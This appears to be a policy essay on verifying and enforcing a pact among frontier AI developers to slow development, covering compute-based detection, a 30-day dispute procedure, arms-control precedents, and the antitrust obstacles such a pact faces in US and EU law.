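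Records of inputs are a more promising basis for an AI pact than sales figures, which wouldn't change if a developer raced without releasing anything. A chipmaker's deliveries should match what its buyers declare, and a cloud provider's invoices should match its customers' job logs. To hide 5,000 rented chips, A would have to persuade the provider to lie too.

Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2011) describe cartels in citric acid and vitamins that, like the lysine cartel, used sales reports to decide which members had to compensate the others. Members of such a scheme have an incentive to underreport. If developer A used 130 units of compute against a cap of 100, it could avoid paying by reporting 100. The scheme therefore needs either a record kept by someone else or a penalty that grows when the reported total is implausibly low.

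### Which company did it

Some indicators cover the whole industry, such as total electricity use or total chip sales. Suppose outsiders can estimate only the members' combined compute, with a typical error of 20 percent, and set the alarm threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate. One member then uses three times its share.

| Number of members | Rise in the combined figure | Detection rate | Response needed |
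|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Almost 100% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 40% | 64% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 20% | 26% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 10% | 13% | 14.6 |

At this false alarm rate, a developer loses only 13.8 even if the punishment is racing forever, so the 20-member pact fails. A lower alarm line could make the pact work, but it would cause more false alarms. With 100 members, no line works, because one member's breach raises the total by 2 percent and changes the chance of an alarm by at most 4 percentage points. The most severe punishment in the example, a loss of 20 starting a quarter later, would then lower a cheat's payoff by 0.9 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.72 on average, less than the 1 it gains by cheating.

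Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, prove a general version of this result. They use differential privacy, a limit from computer science on how much any one person's data can change the probability of a published result. When one player's conduct hardly changes the probability of any signal, the players can do little better than if they played only once. In the example of A and B, everyone races. The theorem also covers private signals, so letting each member make its own estimate of the total wouldn't help.

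Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so a combined figure could reveal that something was wrong. But in a pact with five members, all five would be suspects. The members could respond only by all racing or by inspecting everyone, and a company that cheated might hope an innocent one would be blamed.

Measuring each company separately solves both problems. If company A triples its compute, its reading triples whether the pact has two members or 100. The number of false accusations still grows with the number of readings, so members of a large pact need to inspect a company before punishing it.

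Evidence about one company also has to come from more than one source. If only company C can observe company A, and C reports a breach, company B can't tell whether A cheated or C is lying. In a network example, Berwanger and Ramanujam find that at least two witnesses must detect any deviation, and that anyone else must hear of it by two separate routes, since a single messenger could change the message. In an AI pact, the two witnesses might be an embedded evaluator and a cloud provider, each reporting directly to every member.

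The pact must also specify which company is responsible for a given chip or model. A developer can rent chips through a subsidiary or pay a contractor to train a model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95 percent of the agents in OpenAI's July incident ran on an internal research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who identified only the Sol agents couldn't have told from the model alone who was running them. A simple rule would hold each member responsible for all compute that it owns, rents or pays for, and for whatever its models do on it.

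### From alarm to response in 30 days

The members could agree on a timetable like the one below, which takes 30 days from the alarm to the response. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The monitor confirms that the reading crossed the line | Day 0 |
| Notice | The monitor tells all members at the same time which company is under review and why | Day 2 |
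| Explanation | The company answers in writing and hands over its job logs | Day 9 |
| Inspection | Inspectors who did not produce the first reading examine the chips and records | Day 21 |
| Ruling | A panel with no ties to any member finds a breach, no breach, or obstruction | Day 28 |
| Response | An outside holder pays out the deposit and closer inspection begins | Day 30 |
| Appeal | A different panel considers new evidence and can order repayment | Day 60 |

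The notice prevents the spiral between A and B, because everyone learns of the alarm at once and nobody may respond before the ruling. Obstruction has to lead to the same response as a breach, or a guilty company would do best to withhold its logs. The response begins before the appeal, so it should be one that the panel can reverse, such as taking a deposit that the holder can later return, rather than two quarters of racing.

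A guilty company could keep racing during the review. An extra month would be worth about 0.3 to A, so the response would have to be about a third harsher to deter the breach. To prevent this, the notice could require A to stop the disputed jobs until the ruling. If A were found innocent, the pact could add the lost computing time to its later allowance.

Some alarms need less investigation. If inspectors find an undeclared cluster of chips, or a company expels its evaluator, the panel could rule within a week.

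### How arms control bodies handled suspicions

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss suspected breaches of their first agreements on strategic arms. Its members met in private. They had no inspectors, no judge and no deadline for an answer, and either side could block a joint conclusion.

The commission could clear up an honest misunderstanding. In 1973 the United States noticed what looked like new missile silos at Soviet launch sites. The Soviet Union explained that they were launch-control facilities, and American officials accepted this after further discussion and more intelligence.

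The commission was much less useful against a government that did not want to admit a breach. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Both governments could see the building, so the dispute was about its purpose. An AI pact would face the same difficulty if it had to distinguish safety research from capability research.

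The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure closer to the 30-day timetable. A member has ten days to answer a request for clarification sent through the treaty's executive council. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another's territory, and the council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This avoids the veto that weakened the Standing Consultative Commission. But no government demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because making an accusation is politically damaging and an inspection that found no violation would embarrass the accuser. An AI pact could avoid this problem by having the alarm start the inspection automatically.

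Even a 30-day delay can matter when the response window is short. In Gan's example of two countries, support for the agreement ended about four months sooner if a country needed one month to restart development. A dispute procedure delays the response in the same way. Preparing to restart while the panel deliberates would save time, but preparations can look like a breach, so the agreement would have to list the ones it allows.

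### Why the pact may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se.

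Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pact to pause risks this treatment, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The commitments, notices, verification and penalties for defection that make a pact enforceable also increase the risk, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Clauses that penalised a company for releasing a model early or required it to show rivals its training plans would be especially hard to defend.

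Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject the argument that the pact protects the public. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes competition is good for the public. Felstead grants that a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more generously, but thinks few company lawyers would want to risk triple damages and spend years finding out.

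On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Those statements show that the executives shared a wish to slow down, but a signed pact with an alarm line would be stronger evidence of an agreement.

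European law raises similar problems. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements that bring progress and share the benefits with consumers. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for a pacing pact, which would also restrain how far competitors improve their products, although the pact would aim to reduce a danger and the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been.

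### What officials and lawyers have said

US officials have mostly been unsympathetic to an exemption. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, signaled her preference for competition in the title of a 2025 keynote, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026), and a pact that made releases rarer would remove that evidence.

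After Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Ferguson feared that regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later made the same complaint about a broad exemption.

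Officials have not ruled out all cooperation. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a senior US official said on 17 September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. It also reports that the EU's antitrust chief argued the same day that competition reduces the risks of AI. The Justice Department and the FTC had already asked in February for public comments on new guidance for collaborations among competitors, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

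The companies disagree about how much permission they need. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman also wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. But he meant work that would give the public confidence in AI safety, which is much easier to defend than a limit on the speed of AI development. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had asked for legal certainty for sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. It left decisions about the pace of AI to democratic processes.

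Lawyers are divided too. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down when they could have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

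Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that if officials accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon have to consider many other social goals.

### Whether a monitor or a mandate would help

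| Arrangement | How it reduces the legal risk | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each company slows down on its own | There is no agreement to attack | No company is bound |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Rivals need not exchange plans | One company's failed test can still halt another's work |
| Agencies issue guidance or approve a specific plan | A federal case becomes less likely | Customers and state attorneys general can still sue |
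| A statute sets the limit | Companies are obeying the law, not conspiring | Private terms that go beyond the statute |

An independent monitor can remove part of the problem by giving members only a yes-or-no finding. Members then don't learn one another's release plans, which they could use to coordinate prices or products. But they would still be promising to slow down. Felstead considers separate contracts with a common auditor "more defensible" than a direct pact, though the commitments would still work like a joint restraint.

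Government encouragement does not give companies antitrust immunity either. In its 1940 *Socony-Vacuum* decision, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme did not make the companies immune. The White House accord is voluntary, so it would probably give little protection to companies that added their own speed limit. According to Holland & Knight, existing safe harbours also give only partial protection. One example is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers certain joint research.

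Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem in the United States, but he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one. Such a statute would not settle the question in Europe, where the same companies sell their models.

The statute would also need to cover punishment. If it only set a compute cap and left the companies to punish one another, their private penalties could still be illegal. It could have a public agency collect the penalties instead. In the example of A and B, a penalty of 2.5 paid to the government would make the pact worth 28.9 to each developer, compared with 30 if the suspect paid its rival. Each would lose 1.1 because penalties for false alarms would go to the government rather than to the other developer, but neither would profit from accusing the other.
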